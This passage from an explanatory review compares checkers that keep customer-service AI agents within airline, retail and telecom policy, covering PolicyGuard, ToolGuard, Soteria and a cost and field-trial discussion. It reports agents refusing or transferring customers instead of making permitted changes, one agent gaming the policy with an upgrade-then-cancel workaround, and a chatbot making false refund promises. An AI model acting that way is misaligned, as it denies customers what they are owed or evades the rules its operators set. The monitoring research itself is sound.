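> C(c, 4) / C(n, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 attempts from *n*. With exactly four attempts, the score is 1 if all succeed and 0 otherwise. With eight attempts and six successes, it is 15/70, or 21%. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 64% of single attempts but managed all four on only 46% of tasks.

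### A checker that reads the conversation

In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested a model judge for such agents. (Malik and colleagues' contract-review system of the same name is unrelated.) Before the agent changes a record, a second copy of the same model reads the policy, a checklist for that type of change, and the whole conversation. It then either allows the change or blocks it and explains what is missing. The researchers compared the judge with ToolGuard, which turns the policy into Python code that checks the details of the proposed change but can't read the conversation.

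The table shows the number of airline tasks on which all four attempts succeeded, with no check, with ToolGuard and with PolicyGuard.

| Agent | All tasks (50) | Should refuse (24) | Should make a change (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23 / 26 / 29 | 18 / 21 / 24 | 5 / 5 / 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 / 29 / 39 | 23 / 24 / 24 | 13 / 5 / 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 / 22 / 30 | 18 / 19 / 24 | 6 / 3 / 6 |

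PolicyGuard did better than the code for every agent and got all 24 refusals right, but almost all of its gain came from refusals. Customers who were entitled to a change were hardly more likely to get it reliably, and with ToolGuard some became less likely. On retail and telecom, where the researchers tested only GPT-5.4, PolicyGuard got one more task right out of 114 in each.

According to the published counts, in tasks where the agent was supposed to make a change, ToolGuard blocked 74 to 79% of the attempted changes and PolicyGuard blocked 36 to 55%. Many of these blocks were justified, for example because the agent hadn't asked for confirmation, so the percentages aren't rates of wrongful blocking. An agent that learns what is missing can usually correct the problem and try again. PolicyGuard's explanations made this easier than ToolGuard's fixed error messages did, and PolicyGuard added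 fewer turns to conversations.

When the researchers hid the conversation from a simpler version of PolicyGuard, none of the 104 attempts at tasks that required a change succeeded. By their count, 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depend on what someone has said or what the agent has already looked up. These results favour a second model over code that sees only the proposed change, but the researchers didn't test any solver-based guard.

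*POLICYGUIDE* (2026), an August follow-up by the same researchers, turns each policy into a map of steps. The verifier now runs every time the customer speaks and gives the agent its next step. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded rose from 19% to 61% in telecom, but only from 60% to 61% in retail. Telecom policies contain many more steps that have to happen in a fixed order, so guiding the agent seems to have been more useful there than blocking its actions.

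They also found that an agent can reach a good outcome without following the required process. Only 35% of the telecom conversations that the unguided agent completed successfully included every required step in the right order, compared with 63% with the new verifier.

### Formal specifications for agents

*Soteria* has the strongest results for formal methods. Its makers wrote 24 logical formulas for the airline policy and 33 for the retail policy. Before the agent acts, a program verifier checks its plan against the formulas. A monitor then blocks any action that would break one.

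The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in a single attempt. The figures in brackets count only tasks completed without breaking a formula. Soteria's two figures are the same because its monitor enforces those formulas.

| Model | Airline, no check | Airline, Soteria | Retail, no check | Retail, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48 (34) | 60 | 27 (20) | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52 (28) | 62 | 38 (34) | 46 |
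| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58 (30) | 70 | 39 (32) | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 (52) | 88 | 54 (46) | 90 |

The figures outside the brackets are the fairer comparison because the benchmark scores them independently of Soteria's formulas. On those figures, every model still did better with Soteria, and Opus's gain on retail was very large.

Little of that gain seems to come from catching errors. On the retail tasks, the unguarded Opus often gathered everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a person instead of making the change. It used the required tool in 57% of the tasks that called for one. Soteria gave it a plan of what to do and when. On the airline tasks, an unverified plan raised completion by six points for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Verifying the plan changed completion by two points, up for one model and down for the other. Verification and the monitor mattered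 more for preventing violations, which the monitor eliminated.

The researchers corrected and added formulas while auditing the results, so the formulas may fit these tasks better than new tasks. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%. AgentSpec, a simpler rule monitor, scored 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The formulas also depend on how the policy is interpreted. In one airline task, an agent upgraded a booking to business class so that the customer could cancel it, and then cancelled it. Soteria's makers call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but the agent got full marks on the benchmark. Either the benchmark missed a violation or its makers interpreted the policy differently.

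The paper doesn't report how often the checks wrongly blocked actions. Completion rose on the conversational tasks, which suggests that wrongful blocks did little harm overall in those tasks. On Toolathlon, a set of file and document tasks, completion fell from 30% to 19% for Opus and from 16% to 9% for Haiku, so the checks may have prevented some legitimate work.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, found that a gate that refuses actions at the wrong stage of a task can help or hurt. On the airline tasks, it raised single-attempt success from 39% to 54% for a model with 235 billion parameters and made no difference for a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On another benchmark, where the right moment to act depended on interpreting free text, the gate enforced mistaken judgements, and the smaller model did worse than with no help.

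### From actions to answers

These results apply only partly to a chatbot that answers questions. A program can check a proposed cancellation directly, because it consists of a booking number and a named operation, and the facts come from the airline's database. An answer in ordinary English first has to be translated into a form that a program can check, and many of the errors in Amazon's system arise during that translation.

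PolicyGuard and ToolGuard also run only when an agent is about to change a record, and Soteria's monitor runs only when the agent uses a tool. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyGuard doesn't separately check spoken commitments, such as promising a refund without issuing it. Air Canada's chatbot made this kind of mistake, and because it changed no records, such a guard would have had nothing to block.

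According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), to succeed on the benchmark's airline and retail tasks, an agent must leave the database correct and tell the customer all the essential information. But an agent could presumably pass and still make a false promise, since the test checks for missing information.

Specific feedback works better than a bare refusal, and this is the finding most likely to transfer. It held for PolicyGuard's explanations and the counterexamples in the machine-safety questions, and a chatbot can use both kinds of feedback.

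### What checking costs

Each time an answer is rewritten, Amazon's system has to check it again, which takes 5 to 15 seconds and three calls to a language model. An answer rewritten three times needs four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds and 12 calls for translation, plus three calls for rewriting. Ten rounds would take one to three minutes. That wait may be acceptable for an email about parental leave, but many people would abandon a live chat.

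The agent systems are quicker, but they still add delay and expense. Soteria's planning typically adds 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model. It raised the cost of an airline task from 3 to 13 cents with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents with Opus. The verifier in *POLICYGUIDE* costs about 40 cents per conversation.

People's time is probably the largest expense. Vetting one airline's refund policy took several person-hours, and writing Soteria's formulas took a few hours for each benchmark. The same work can serve thousands of conversations, although an organization has to redo some of it whenever the policy changes.

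Deferring answers to staff costs money. Even after three rounds of rewriting, 54% of the answers about the six businesses' policies weren't Valid. If a company got 1,000 such questions a day and staff spent five minutes on each unapproved answer, the work would take 45 hours a day, or about six full-time employees. The company could instead send some of these answers with a caveat, or check only the questions where a mistake would be expensive. Both options save money but give those customers less protection.

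### The missing field trial

None of the experiments above measured what happened to real customers. Bayless and colleagues write that organizations in education, finance and logistics have adopted Amazon's service, but they give no error rates from before or after adoption. Adoption shows that these organizations expected the service to be useful, but it doesn't show whether their customers got better answers.

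A company that already runs a chatbot could find out whether checking gives users better answers by randomly assigning customers to one of three groups. All three would use the same language model and documents. The first group would get unchecked answers, the second would get answers reviewed by a model judge, and the third would get answers tested by a solver. Both checkers would have the same number of rewriting rounds and the same rules for passing a question to staff.

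People who know the policy would then grade a random sample of the final answers customers received, without knowing which group each answer came from. The sample should include answers from staff, who can also misread a refund policy. Graders should also mark answers that are correct but useless. The company would record how long customers waited, how many gave up, how much staff time each group needed, and how many customers later disputed a decision.

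If 3% of final answers are wrong without a check, the graders would need about 1,500 answers per group to reliably detect a fall to 1.5%. Detecting a difference between the solver and the judge would take many more, since that difference is probably smaller. A large retailer or benefits agency could collect that many conversations in days, so grading would be the main expense.
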